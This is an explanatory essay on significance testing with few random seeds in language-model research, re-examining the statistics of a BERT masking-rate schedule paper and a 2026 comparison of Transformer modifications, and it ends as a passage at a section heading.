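With three seeds, there are 27 equally likely draws, and one of them consists of the lowest-scoring seed three times. Its probability of 3.7% exceeds the 2.5% in the lower tail, so the interval starts at the lowest score and, by the same reasoning, ends at the highest. The interval therefore misses the true mean when all three scores fall on the same side of it, which happens in a quarter of experiments.

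A bootstrap over a few seeds can also make p-values too small. If a method wins on every paired seed, it wins in every resample, so a bootstrap over seeds alone gives a p-value of zero. But if the two methods were equally good, the new one would still win on all three seeds in one experiment out of eight, and on all five in one out of 32. Resampling the test questions as well adds some variation but doesn't make up for having so few seeds. The MNLI result of p < 0.001 is based on five pretraining seeds, so it is better read as good evidence of an improvement than as a risk of error below one in a thousand.

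Tests based on ranks or signs show this limit clearly. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* notes that a two-sided Wilcoxon test on five paired seeds cannot reach p < 0.05, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625. For four seeds, *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) lists all 256 possible draws and uses the resulting intervals only to describe the observed runs.

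Extra draws do not help with this, but they are still worth doing because they reduce the randomness of the simulation. With the 1,000 draws that Sellam and colleagues used, a p-value of 0.05 could easily come out between 0.036 and 0.064. With the 10,000 that *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* recommends, the range narrows to 0.046 to 0.054.

The masking-rate study in the next section has three pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning runs each, so for this purpose it has three units, not fifteen. With only three units, a t interval on the per-seed averages is safer than a bootstrap, although it assumes normally distributed scores and leaves out test-question noise. Researchers can also require a result to be significant under both methods. Kotte (2026), in *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong*, used three seeds to test whether a second model helps to flag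 another model's errors. Of 18 planned comparisons, 12 were significant under both a bootstrap over seeds and test sentences and a t interval with two degrees of freedom.

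## Masking-rate schedules: is a gain of 0.17 GLUE points significant?

When a model is pretrained with three seeds and each pretrained model is fine-tuned five times, a t-test can use a sample size of either three or fifteen, and the choice can decide whether a small gain is significant. This problem affects the main result of *Dynamic Masking Rate Schedules for MLM Pretraining* (Ankner, Saphra and colleagues, 2023). BERT learns by predicting hidden words in its training text, and usually 15% of the words are hidden. Ankner and colleagues started by hiding 30% and steadily lowered the share to 15% during pretraining.

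For BERT-base, this schedule averaged 84.29 on GLUE, compared with 84.12 for a constant rate of 30%, with three pretraining runs each. For BERT-large, with two pretraining runs per schedule, lowering the rate from 40% to 25% during pretraining raised the average from 86.97 to 87.22. Ankner and colleagues describe both gains as statistically significant. The gain of 0.46 points in the paper's abstract is measured against the usual 15% rate, which did worse than 30%.

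The published averages are means of nine columns, because MNLI counts once for each of its two test sections. The table shows the change in each score, relative to a constant 30% masking rate, under three schedules that lower the rate from 30% to 15%. The linear schedule is the main one. The cosine schedule follows a smooth curve, and the step schedule drops to 15% halfway through training.

| Task | Linear | Cosine | Step |
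|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, matched | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.15 |
| MNLI, mismatched | +0.30 | +0.14 | +0.26 |
| QNLI | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| QQP | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
| RTE | −0.31 | +1.11 | +1.15 |
| SST-2 | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.03 |
| MRPC | −0.31 | −0.24 | −0.62 |
| CoLA | +1.72 | +0.21 | +0.23 |
| STS-B | +0.02 | −0.21 | −0.26 |
| Average | +0.17 | +0.15 | +0.11 |

CoLA adds 0.19 to the linear schedule's average, more than the whole gain. With the other two schedules, the CoLA gain almost disappears and RTE accounts for most or all of the improvement. CoLA and RTE each have fewer than 10,000 training examples, and *How does the task complexity of masked pretraining objectives affect downstream performance?* (2023) found that SDs over five runs tended to be larger on GLUE tasks that small. The smaller gains on MNLI appear with all three schedules and are more likely to reflect a real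 effect.

### The test and Hochberg's correction

For each column, Ankner and colleagues took the schedule with the highest mean and ran a one-sided t-test of whether each of the others was worse. A one-sided test needs a smaller t than a two-sided test, which is appropriate when researchers choose the direction in advance, but here the direction depended on the scores. If two schedules are equally good, the one with the higher mean will appear significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5% level about 10% of the time.

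Running several tests also makes false alarms more likely. Ankner and colleagues corrected for this with Hochberg's step-up procedure:

1. Sort the p-values from largest to smallest.
2. Compare the largest with 0.05. If it is no higher, every result is significant.
3. Otherwise, compare the second largest with 0.05/2, the third largest with 0.05/3, and so on. The first p-value to pass is significant, and so are all the smaller ones.

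Suppose two tests give p-values of 0.03 and 0.04. Both are significant under Hochberg's procedure because the larger one is below 0.05. Holm's correction starts with the smaller p-value and compares it with 0.05/2 = 0.025. Since 0.03 is above that threshold, neither result is significant. Hochberg's procedure can find more differences, but its guarantee against false positives requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a suitable way. Tests that compare several schedules with the same winner are usually positively related because they all use the winner's scores.

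The correction probably made no difference to the main result. The BERT-base comparison had two baselines, constant masking rates of 15% and 30%. The lead over 15% is much larger, so it presumably had the smaller p-value. The 0.17-point lead over 30% would then have the larger p-value, which Hochberg's procedure compares with the ordinary threshold of 0.05. The BERT-large comparison had only one baseline, so it needed no correction.

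### Three runs or fifteen?

The paper gives no SDs, and neither did its first version, which covered only BERT-base. The paper also doesn't state how the SD of the average was calculated, how many runs went into the test, or whether the test was Welch's or Student's, which assumes equal variances. But we can work backwards from the gain to find how small the SD must have been for the gain to be significant.

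If both schedules have n runs and the same SD, s, then t is the gain divided by s√(2/n). With n = 3 there are at most 4 degrees of freedom and the one-sided threshold is 2.13, so the gain of 0.17 is significant only if s is below 0.17/(2.13 × 0.816) = 0.10. With n = 15 there are up to 28 degrees of freedom and the threshold is 1.70, so s can be as high as 0.17/(1.70 × 0.365) = 0.27.

These two limits apply to different SDs. With n = 15, s is the SD of single fine-tuned results. With n = 3, s is the SD of three means, each taken over the five fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model. Averaging removes some of the fine-tuning noise.

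Raffel and colleagues measured a single-run SD of 0.235 for T5's GLUE average, and the three models in *On Losses for Modern Language Models* had single-run SDs of 0.198 to 0.273. Counting MNLI twice gives the noisier tasks less weight, which should lower these SDs by about a tenth, so 0.20 is a reasonable guess for the SD of a single BERT-base run.

If all this variation came from fine-tuning, averaging five runs would reduce the SD to 0.09, just under the limit for n = 3. But the SD would stay below 0.10 only if pretraining accounted for no more than about 5% of the variance. Sellam and colleagues found shares of 5% to 35% for individual answers, and the share could be higher for an averaged score, as in the MosaicBERT example. If it were 30%, the SD of the five-run means would be 0.13.

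The next table assumes an SD of 0.13 when n counts pretraining runs and 0.20 when n counts fine-tuning runs. The table uses the same guesses for BERT-large, whose true SDs could be quite different.

| Model | Runs counted | SD limit, one-sided | SD limit, two-sided | Assumed SD | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| BERT-base | 15 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
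| BERT-large | 2 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| BERT-large | 10 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

Both gains lose their significance if we count only pretraining runs as independent samples, instead of every fine-tuning run. The limits for two and three runs are also lenient, because Welch's test often has fewer degrees of freedom than Student's. With two runs per schedule, Welch's test has between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, so the one-sided threshold for t can be as high as 6.31.

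The pretraining run is the right unit of replication, because the masking schedule changes pretraining and the paper's claim is about what would happen in new pretraining runs. If pretraining accounts for 30% of the variance, counting all fifteen fine-tuning runs as independent would understate the standard error by a third. A one-sided test would then give a significant result for two equally good schedules about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

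The paper's other significant results suggest that the test used n = 15. Ankner and colleagues report that the linear schedule beat the constant 30% rate on three of eight GLUE tasks. According to the bold type in their table, the three are CoLA and the two sections of MNLI. On the matched section the lead was only 0.11 points, which would be significant with n = 3 only if the SD were below 0.06. With n = 15, the limit is 0.18. Zhong and colleagues measured SDs of 0.2 to 0.3 for MNLI accuracy, and averaging five fine-tuning runs cannot reduce an SD of 0.2 to less than 0.09. Significance therefore requires an unusually small SD with either count, but a more extreme one with n = 3. The BERT-large results also suggest the larger count, since significant gains on four of eight tasks would be surprising with only two runs per schedule.

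*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020), a comparison of five BERT-like models for images and text, avoids this ambiguity. It pretrained each model ten times and fine-tuned each result once on each of four tasks, so every score on a task comes from its own pretraining run, and n is ten. Changing only the seed moved scores by more than a point on several tasks.

If the schedules shared pretraining seeds, a paired test would also be possible. With three pairs, the gain of 0.17 would be significant in a one-sided test if the SD of the differences were below 0.10. Readers could not run this test even if the paper printed an SD for each schedule, because separate SDs do not determine the covariance between two methods. Wang and colleagues point this out and decline to infer paired error bars from separate SDs.

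### How large a gain the test can detect

The power of a test is its chance of giving a significant result when there is a true difference of a given size. The table shows the smallest true difference that Welch's test detects with 80% power, assuming normally distributed scores with equal SDs. The last column converts the one-sided figures to GLUE points for an SD of 0.20.

| Runs per method | Two-sided test, in SDs | One-sided test, in SDs | One-sided test, in GLUE points |
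|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

Going from three runs to five reduces the detectable difference by more than a third, partly because the SE is smaller and partly because the extra degrees of freedom lower the threshold for t.

To detect a true gain of 0.17 points with 80% power, a one-sided test would need about 18 runs per schedule, each with its own pretraining and one fine-tuning run per task. If averaging five fine-tuning runs from each pretrained model lowers the SD to 0.13, about nine pretraining runs per schedule are enough. With only three, the power is about 30%, and an observed gain would usually have to exceed 0.23 points to be significant.

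Low power also weakens the claim that the new schedule "achieves parity" on the tasks where the difference was not significant. RTE had an SD of 1.39 in the T5 runs. If averaging five fine-tuning runs reduced this by a third, a test on three pretraining runs would have 80% power only for differences of about 2.5 points or more. The linear schedule scored 0.31 points lower than the constant 30% rate on RTE, but the test could easily miss a real loss several times larger. *Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a re-examination of methods that apply language models to graph data, states that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence.

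### What happens when Welch's test uses a zero-covariance SD

Welch's test needs the SD of the average score, which can't be computed from per-task SDs alone. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a study of how AI systems choose software tools, reports SDs over three seeds for dozens of task domains but gives none for the overall mean, explaining that this would require the domain scores for each seed.

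An SD calculated by assuming zero covariance between tasks makes t too large when the tasks are positively correlated. It can also have more degrees of freedom than the n − 1 of a directly measured SD, which lowers the threshold that t has to reach.

Satterthwaite's formula gives the approximate number of degrees of freedom for T tasks. It matches the variance estimate to a chi-square distribution with the same relative variation.

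If a variance estimate has ν degrees of freedom and the scores are normally distributed, the estimate has mean σ² and variance 2σ⁴/ν. We can rearrange this to get

ν = 2 × (mean of the estimate)² / (variance of the estimate)

The zero-covariance estimate is V = (1/T²) × Σ sⱼ², where sⱼ is the SD of task j over n runs. Its mean is (1/T²) × Σ σⱼ². If the tasks are independent, the variances of the separate estimates add up, and the variance of V is (1/T⁴) × Σ 2σⱼ⁴/(n − 1). Substituting both into the expression for ν gives

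ν = (n − 1) × (Σ σⱼ²)² / Σ σⱼ⁴

In practice, researchers replace each σⱼ with the measured sⱼ. If all the SDs are equal, the fraction is T²σ⁴/(Tσ⁴) = T, so the zero-covariance SD has T(n − 1) degrees of freedom. If one task supplies almost all the variance, the fraction is close to 1 and there are little more than n − 1 degrees of freedom. With T5's SDs for the eight GLUE tasks, the fraction is 3.6, so three runs would give about 7 degrees of freedom, compared with 16 if the SDs were equal.

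In an invented example, two methods have three pretraining seeds each and differ by 0.9 points on an average of eight tasks. Every task has an SD of 1 point, every pair of tasks has a correlation of 0.3, and the measured SDs equal the true ones. Ignoring the covariance between tasks gives the average an SD of 1/√8 = 0.35. Including it gives the correct SD of 0.62, which is 1.76 times as large.

| SD used | Degrees of freedom | t | Two-sided p |
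|---|---|---|---|
| Directly measured, 0.62 | 4 | 1.77 | 0.15 |
| Zero-covariance, 0.35 | 4 | 3.12 | 0.04 |
| Zero-covariance, 0.35 | 32 | 3.12 | 0.004 |

The smaller SD alone makes the result significant, and the extra degrees of freedom then divide the p-value by nine. The smallest lead that counts as significant falls from 1.41 points to 0.59.

Correlation between tasks also makes the figure of 32 degrees of freedom too high. When task scores rise and fall together, so do their variance estimates, and eight related estimates contain less information than eight independent ones. For equal SDs and a common correlation r, each method has T(n − 1)/(1 + (T − 1)r²) degrees of freedom. In the example, this gives 9.8 for each method and about 20 for the comparison. This correction does not fix the SD, so t is still too large.

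Software that runs Welch's test from summary figures usually takes a mean, an SD and a number of runs, and automatically uses n − 1 degrees of freedom for each SD. This is cautious if the tasks are independent. Using the larger number of degrees of freedom relies on the zero-covariance assumption twice, for the SD and for the degrees of freedom.

Welch's t also depends on whether the SD was computed by dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 or by n, which is the default in some software. *Big Claims, Small Margins* ran the test on published means and SDs, and first multiplied SDs computed with n by √(n/(n − 1)). Without that step, t would be 22% too large with three runs per method and 41% too large with two. Where a paper gave no SD or number of runs, *Big Claims, Small Margins* reported only the difference and marked its significance as not assessable. The masking-rate gains belong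 in the same category.

### Choosing the best schedule from a sweep

Ankner and colleagues chose the 30%-to-15% schedule after trying many alternatives. They first compared five constant rates from 15% to 35%, and 30% had the best GLUE average. They then kept 30% as the starting rate and tried six final rates, three lower and three higher. They used the same GLUE scores to choose this schedule and to measure its gain.

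The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because a schedule is more likely to score highest if its runs were lucky. With three pretraining runs and an SD of 0.13, the mean for one schedule has an SE of 0.075. If six schedules were equally good, the highest of their means would exceed the true value by 1.27 SEs on average, or about 0.10 points.

However, the constant 30% rate was itself chosen as the best of five. If those five were equally good, its score would be too high by about 0.09 points. The two biases nearly cancel, so selection probably adds little to the gain of 0.17. Selection could inflate the gain of 0.46 over the usual 15% rate more, because Ankner and colleagues did not choose that baseline for its score. If all eleven schedules were equally good, the best of the other ten would beat the 15% rate by about 0.12 points on average. The observed gain is much larger,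 which is good evidence that 15% was a worse choice in this set-up.

The sweep also helps to rule out the possibility that the linear schedule from 30% to 15% did better only because of its average masking rate, 22.5%. Constant rates of 20% and 25% averaged only 83.92 and 83.94. There was no such check for BERT-large, whose schedule from 40% to 25% has an average rate of 32.5%. The only constant rate in that comparison was 40%, which Ankner and colleagues took from earlier work because a sweep would have required too much compute.

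The standard remedy for selection bias is to retrain the winner and its main rival with new seeds and test only those runs. The scores are the same in the sweep tables and the main comparison, so the BERT-base result does not come from new runs.

### Checkpoints and other evidence

Ankner and colleagues also tested BERT-base on GLUE after every 10,000 pretraining steps. The linear schedule matched or beat both constant rates at every checkpoint. This is weaker evidence than the same results from separate runs would be, because all the checkpoints come from the same few pretraining runs. A run that scores high by chance at 50,000 steps is likely to score high at 60,000 too. The early checkpoints also provide little information about the schedule. After 10,000 of roughly 70,000 steps, it has lowered the masking rate only from 30% to about 28%, so any lead over a constant 30% at that point is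 probably mostly due to chance.

The paper also reports that the linear schedule reached the constant 30% rate's best score in 1.65 times fewer steps, an estimate based on curves fitted to the checkpoint scores. The linear schedule reached that score after about 42,000 steps and gained only about 0.17 points over the remaining 28,000 or so. Because the curve is so flat there, a small error in either score could change the estimated speed-up considerably.

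Reversing the schedule produced a much larger difference. When the rate rose from 15% to 30%, the GLUE average was 83.71, 0.58 points lower than when it fell from 30% to 15%. With three pretraining runs and an SD of 0.13, t is about 5.5. This supports lowering the rate rather than raising it, but does not show that lowering it is better than keeping it at 30%. The falling schedule and the constant 30% rate had the same average pretraining loss, 1.56.

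On BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge that needs no fine-tuning, the falling schedule scored 82.70, the constant 15% rate 82.44 and the constant 30% rate 82.13. Ankner and colleagues count a schedule as matching the best if its mean plus one SE reaches the best score. By this rule the 15% rate matches and the 30% rate does not, so the SE for the 15% rate must be at least 0.26. If this is an SE over three pretraining runs and the other schedules have similar SEs, the falling schedule's lead of 0.57 over the 30% rate has a t of at most 1.55. The one-sided p-value is then about 0.10 or more, although the paper calls this improvement significant.

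The best supporting evidence comes from a second training objective. Ankner and colleagues replaced some words with random ones, instead of hiding them, and trained BERT-base to detect the replacements. Lowering the replacement rate from 30% to 15% gave a GLUE average of 83.60, compared with 83.42 for a constant 15% and 83.33 for a constant 30%. RTE fell by 1.23 points compared with the constant 15% rate, but most other scores rose, so the gain of 0.18 does not depend on a single task. BERT-large's scores also rose in eight of the nine columns. Both experiments used new pretraining runs and a 15-point decrease that Ankner and colleagues had already chosen, which avoids most of the selection problem.

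Combining the three gains gives a stronger test than any of them alone. If the SD of the five-run means is 0.13 in every experiment, the gains of 0.17, 0.25 and 0.18 are 1.6, 1.9 and 1.7 SEs above zero. Adding these values and dividing by √3 gives a combined z-score of 3.0, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.001. If the SD is 0.20, the z-score falls to 2.0 and the p-value rises to 0.025. BERT-large could be even noisier, since Nadeem and colleagues found its fine-tuning results highly variable.

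## Twenty Transformer modifications: Welch's test with three seeds

The masking-rate paper gives no scores for individual runs, so readers cannot repeat its t-tests. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for each run in one of its main comparisons. It tests proposed changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, and updates *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), which tried more than 40 changes on much smaller models and found that most did not help. The 2021 paper gives margins of error for the training loss early in each run, but not for the task scores.

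Zhao and colleagues compare 19 modifications with an unmodified baseline, which they include in their count of 20. They trained every model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using the same settings. They tested the models on 12 tasks without fine-tuning and averaged each model's 12 scores. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.01 is one percentage point.

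The baseline and two modifications had three seeds each, and the other 17 had one. Both repeated modifications change attention, which sets how much a model draws on each earlier word. Attention normally uses a function called softmax to turn relevance scores into positive weights that add up to 1. QK-Norm rescales the vectors used to compute those scores, while Softpick sets the smallest weights to zero. Zhao and colleagues repeated these two because QK-Norm was the strongest attention change that kept softmax and Softpick was the strongest that replaced it.

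### Softpick against the baseline

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 0.4922 | 0.4905 | 0.4931 | 0.4919 | 0.00132 |
| Baseline | 0.4820 | 0.4815 | 0.4853 | 0.4829 | 0.00206 |

Each score is already an average over the 12 tasks, so these are directly measured SDs and include the covariances between tasks.

The arithmetic is easier to read in thousandths. The squared SEs of the two means are 1.32²/3 = 0.581 and 2.06²/3 = 1.421 (using unrounded SDs), which add up to 2.002. The SE of the difference is √2.002 = 1.415. Softpick leads by 9.00, so

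t = 9.00/1.415 = 6.36

degrees of freedom = 2.002² / (0.581²/2 + 1.421²/2) = 3.4

The two-sided p-value is 0.0053, as Zhao and colleagues report. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about 0.005 to 0.013, so the size of the gain is uncertain by a factor of almost three, even though the result is clearly significant.

Both models used seeds 42, 43 and 44. If the paper lists the scores in that order, the seed-by-seed gains are 0.0102, 0.0090 and 0.0078. A paired test on these gives t = 13.0 with two degrees of freedom and p = 0.006. The SE is half as large as in Welch's test, but having fewer degrees of freedom cancels the benefit.

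A small p-value from a few seeds can be a false positive. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two sets of five runs of the same reinforcement learning algorithm, and Welch's test gave p = 0.031. When they repeated such comparisons many times, the test's false-positive rate was somewhat above 5% with few seeds, perhaps because the scores fell into two clusters instead of following a normal distribution.

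### One comparison among nineteen

With 19 tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁹ = 62% if the tests are independent and no modification has any effect. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, or equivalently by multiplying each p-value by that number. The chance that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the corrected chance of a false positive is at most 19 × 0.05/19 = 0.05, whether or not the tests are independent.

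With this correction, Softpick's p-value is 19 × 0.0053 = 0.10 and QK-Norm's is 19 × 0.015 = 0.29, so neither is significant. Zhao and colleagues apply the correction to a different set of p-values, based on z-scores. They leave the Welch results uncorrected, arguing that a test of one method does not depend on how many others are in the catalogue.

That would be right for someone who had decided to test Softpick before seeing any results. But Softpick and QK-Norm got their extra seeds because they had scored well, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. Correcting for all 19 comparisons is therefore cautious, though probably stricter than necessary, because two of the three runs behind each mean came after the selection.

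### Permutation and bootstrap tests

The small p-value from Welch's test depends partly on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. A permutation test doesn't need this assumption. If Softpick made no difference, any three of the six scores would be equally likely to be Softpick's, and there are 20 ways to choose three. The lowest Softpick score is above the highest baseline score, which happens in only one of the 20 choices.

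The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20 = 0.05, and the two-sided value is 0.10 because the opposite arrangement would be just as extreme. With three runs on each side, no set of scores can give a lower p-value, however large the gap between the methods. Reaching the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/19 = 0.0026 would take at least six runs per method, which can be divided between the two methods in 924 ways.

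Zhao and colleagues also used a bootstrap, drawing three runs at a time with replacement. In 10,000 draws, neither Softpick nor QK-Norm ever fell to the baseline's level, so they report the probability of this as zero. No other result was possible. The lowest mean that resampling can produce for Softpick is 0.4905, and the highest for the baseline is 0.4853. A bootstrap gives this zero whenever two sets of scores do not overlap, which happens in one experiment out of ten when two equally good methods have three runs each.

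Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated several tests and found that the bootstrap produced too many false positives unless there were more than 40 seeds. They advise against using it with fewer than 50 seeds, and against permutation tests with fewer than ten. The warning about permutation tests needs qualifying, because an exact test, which counts every arrangement, cannot exceed its stated false-positive rate when the two methods have the same distribution of scores. Its weakness with three seeds is that it can hardly ever detect a difference.

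The bootstrap also causes some confusion about which modifications count as equal to the baseline. Zhao and colleagues treat the baseline's 95% bootstrap interval as the same as the range within two SDs of its mean. With three runs, the bootstrap interval extends only from the lowest score, 0.4815, to the highest, 0.4853. They place seven modifications inside this interval, but four of them are outside it. All seven are within the two-SD range, which runs from about 0.479 to 0.487.

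### Single runs against a three-run baseline

For the main results table, Zhao and colleagues calculated a z-score for each modification from a single run:

z = (score − baseline mean) / baseline SD

They then converted z to a p-value with the normal distribution. HybridNorm, which changes where the network rescales its internal signals, has a z of 3.19 and a p-value of 0.0014. After the Bonferroni correction, its p-value is 0.027, and it is one of only two improvements they still count as significant.

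This calculation treats the baseline's mean and SD as known exactly, although both come from three runs. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare one patient with a small control group. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person who tastes words, explains that z-scores exaggerate how unusual the patient is and increase false positives. Its remedy is a modified t-test by Crawford and Howell. The variance of the difference between one new score and the mean of n others is σ² + σ²/n, so

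t = (score − baseline mean) / (baseline SD × √(1 + 1/n))

The threshold comes from a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. *Improving the Ability to Write Persuasive Texts*, which also studies a single case, notes this too. With three baseline runs, there are two degrees of freedom, and t is z divided by √(4/3) ≈ 1.155.

| Modification | z | Corrected p in the paper | t | p with 2 degrees of freedom | The same p × 19 |
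|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick, first run | 4.47 | 0.00015 | 3.87 | 0.06 | 1 |
| HybridNorm | 3.19 | 0.027 | 2.76 | 0.11 | 1 |
| QK-Norm, first run | 2.51 | 0.23 | 2.17 | 0.16 | 1 |
| LayerScale | −4.42 | 0.00018 | −3.83 | 0.06 | 1 |
| HyperConnections | −9.79 | < 0.0000001 | −8.48 | 0.014 | 0.26 |
| AttnRes | −29.47 | < 0.0000001 | −25.5 | 0.0015 | 0.029 |
| SSMax | −29.94 | < 0.0000001 | −25.9 | 0.0015 | 0.028 |
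| Sigmoid Attention | −77.68 | < 0.0000001 | −67.3 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |

HybridNorm's result is not significant even before correction. None of the 19 modifications shows a significant improvement in a single run by this test, and only three of the failures pass the corrected threshold. A single run would have to differ from the baseline mean by about 0.047 to pass that threshold.

The paper's looser rule, which flags any score more than two SDs from the mean, has a false-positive rate of 23% under the same assumptions. It would flag about four of 19 modifications with no effect, while Zhao and colleagues flag 12. Even their Bonferroni threshold, a z of about 3, has an actual false-positive rate of 12% per comparison instead of the intended 0.26%.

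They acknowledge much of this problem, writing that bootstrap intervals from three runs are too narrow and that a modification's own SD could change the verdict in borderline cases. They also say that three-seed Welch tests for HybridNorm and the other three single-run improvements would be a stricter check, but that the eight extra runs were beyond their budget. In one passage, they say the corrections already rule out all four, which contradicts the corrected p of 0.027 for HybridNorm.

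Those eight runs would have taken less compute than one full run of the 3-billion-parameter model. Each takes about 16 hours on one eight-chip machine, for a total of 128 machine-hours. The full run takes two machines about three days, or 144 machine-hours.

The nine existing runs could already provide a better SD. Zhao and colleagues use the baseline's SD of 0.00208 because it is the largest of the three they measured, which they call conservative. But any SD from three runs is very uncertain, and choosing the largest of three adds only limited protection. If all methods have the same true SD, the three variances can be averaged, which gives an SD of 0.00166 with six degrees of freedom. HybridNorm's p-value is then 0.013, or 0.25 after correction. Softpick's corrected p-value, using all three of its runs, is 0.011, and QK-Norm's is 0.06.

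So Softpick's significance after correction depends on whether all the methods are equally noisy. The measured SDs are consistent with equal noise, but with three runs per method, only very large differences between them would be evidence against it.

### Combining twelve tasks by Stouffer's method

As a further check, Zhao and colleagues ran a one-sided Welch's test on each of the 12 tasks separately and combined the p-values by Stouffer's method. The method converts every p-value into the z-score that would produce it, adds up the z-scores and divides by the square root of their number:

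Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₂) / √12

If there is no real difference, each z has a variance of 1. If the tests are also independent, the sum of the z values has a variance of 12. Dividing that sum by √12 gives Z, which has a variance of 1 and can be compared with a standard normal distribution. QK-Norm has a Z of 2.68 (one-sided p = 0.0037) and Softpick has a Z of 2.85 (one-sided p = 0.0022).

All 12 tests use the same six training runs. If a run that does well on one task tends to do well on others, the z-scores are positively correlated. Zhao and colleagues say this makes Stouffer's method conservative, so the true p-values are no larger than the ones they report.

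The opposite is true. With k tests and a correlation of ρ between every pair of z-scores, the variance of their sum is

k + k(k − 1)ρ

because there are k variances of 1 and k(k − 1) covariances of ρ. Dividing the sum by √k gives Z a variance of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, which is greater than 1 when ρ is positive. Large values of Z then arise by chance more often than the normal distribution predicts. The correct statistic is

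Z / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This is the same inflation factor as for an averaged score with equally noisy tasks. Stouffer's method makes the zero-covariance assumption in another form.

*A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests* (2024) gives the variance of the sum for two tests as 2(1 + ρ). Hartung's correction, described in *Combine and Conquer* (2024), reduces to the formula above when every test has the same weight. Dependence can make the method too strict or too lenient, as R Documentation's *stouffer {poolr}* notes. It is too strict when the correlations are negative.

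| Correlation between tasks | QK-Norm: Z | One-sided p | Softpick: Z | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.68 | 0.004 | 2.85 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | 0.07 | 1.59 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.2 is enough to make both results non-significant. The Pythia models, also tested without fine-tuning, had mean correlations of 0.44 or more, while the T5 runs had none. The paper does not report the task scores of its repeated runs, so readers cannot calculate the correlation for these 12 tasks.

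The combined result summarizes the same runs as the Welch tests on the averages, although Zhao and colleagues also describe it as independent evidence. If those three Softpick runs were lucky, both tests would be wrong. The test on the averages is more reliable because its SD already includes the covariances. The task results do show that the gains don't come from one or two tasks alone, since Softpick's mean is higher than the baseline's on 11 of the 12 tasks and QK-Norm's is higher on nine.

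### Two baseline runs on different hardware

Zhao and colleagues did print all 12 scores for two baseline runs. They trained the baseline once on the type of chip used for the main experiments and once on Nvidia A100 chips, with the same code, settings and data order. The averages were 0.4820 and 0.4821. They present this as a reproduction to within 0.0001 and as evidence that hardware does not explain their results.

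The individual tasks agree much less closely.

| Task | A100 score minus main-hardware score | Squared, in millionths |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | +0.0294 | 864 |
| RACE | +0.0153 | 234 |
| LAMBADA | +0.0029 | 8 |
| ARC-Easy | +0.0017 | 3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.0014 | 2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0000 | 0 |
| HellaSwag | −0.0025 | 6 |
| PIQA | −0.0044 | 19 |
| SocialIQA | −0.0046 | 21 |
| MMLU | −0.0051 | 26 |
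| OpenBookQA | −0.0120 | 144 |
| WinoGrande | −0.0213 | 454 |

The gains add up to 0.0507 and the losses to 0.0499, so they nearly cancel. For independent tasks, the zero-covariance formula gives a typical difference between the averages of √0.00178/12 = 0.0035, where 0.00178 is the sum of the squared differences. The actual difference is about 35 times smaller. With zero covariance, two averages would agree this closely only about 2% of the time.

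Negative covariance between tasks could make close agreement more common, but one pair of runs is not enough to distinguish this from luck. The spread across the baseline's seeds also suggests luck. Their SD is 0.00208, so two runs would typically differ by √2 × 0.00208 = 0.0029, and another pair on the same two types of hardware could easily differ by that much.

The match makes a very large hardware effect on the baseline unlikely. If rounding differences between chips change a run as much as a new seed does, and the SD of 0.00208 is exact, the 95% interval for the hardware effect is about ± 0.006. Allowing for uncertainty in the SD doubles the interval's width. Both intervals are too wide to rule out an effect as large as QK-Norm's gain. The comparison also doesn't test whether hardware affects the modifications, because Zhao and colleagues ran only the baseline on A100 chips.

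These two runs also give a rough estimate of the zero-covariance SD for one run, 0.0035/√2 = 0.0025. The directly measured SD over three seeds is slightly smaller, at 0.0021, so there is no sign of positive covariance between the tasks. But half the zero-covariance variance comes from BoolQ, and the two SDs come from different kinds of repeats. This is too little evidence to justify using Stouffer's method without a correction.

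### What did the seeds change?

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what the seeds changed. According to the methods section, each seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the training data. According to the appendix on data, the order stayed the same in every run, and the seed changed only the initial weights and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

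If the appendix is correct, the SD of 0.00208 leaves out variation from data order, so the spread across training runs with new data orders could be larger. The comparisons would also cover only one order, and if that order suited Softpick, running more seeds with the same order would not reveal it.

An SD that covers only the initial weights still includes an important source of noise, as *Physics of Language Models* showed in experiments on models of similar size. *Signal and Noise* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by defining seed noise and data-order noise separately and measuring each from its own set of runs.

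### Seven gains over one baseline run

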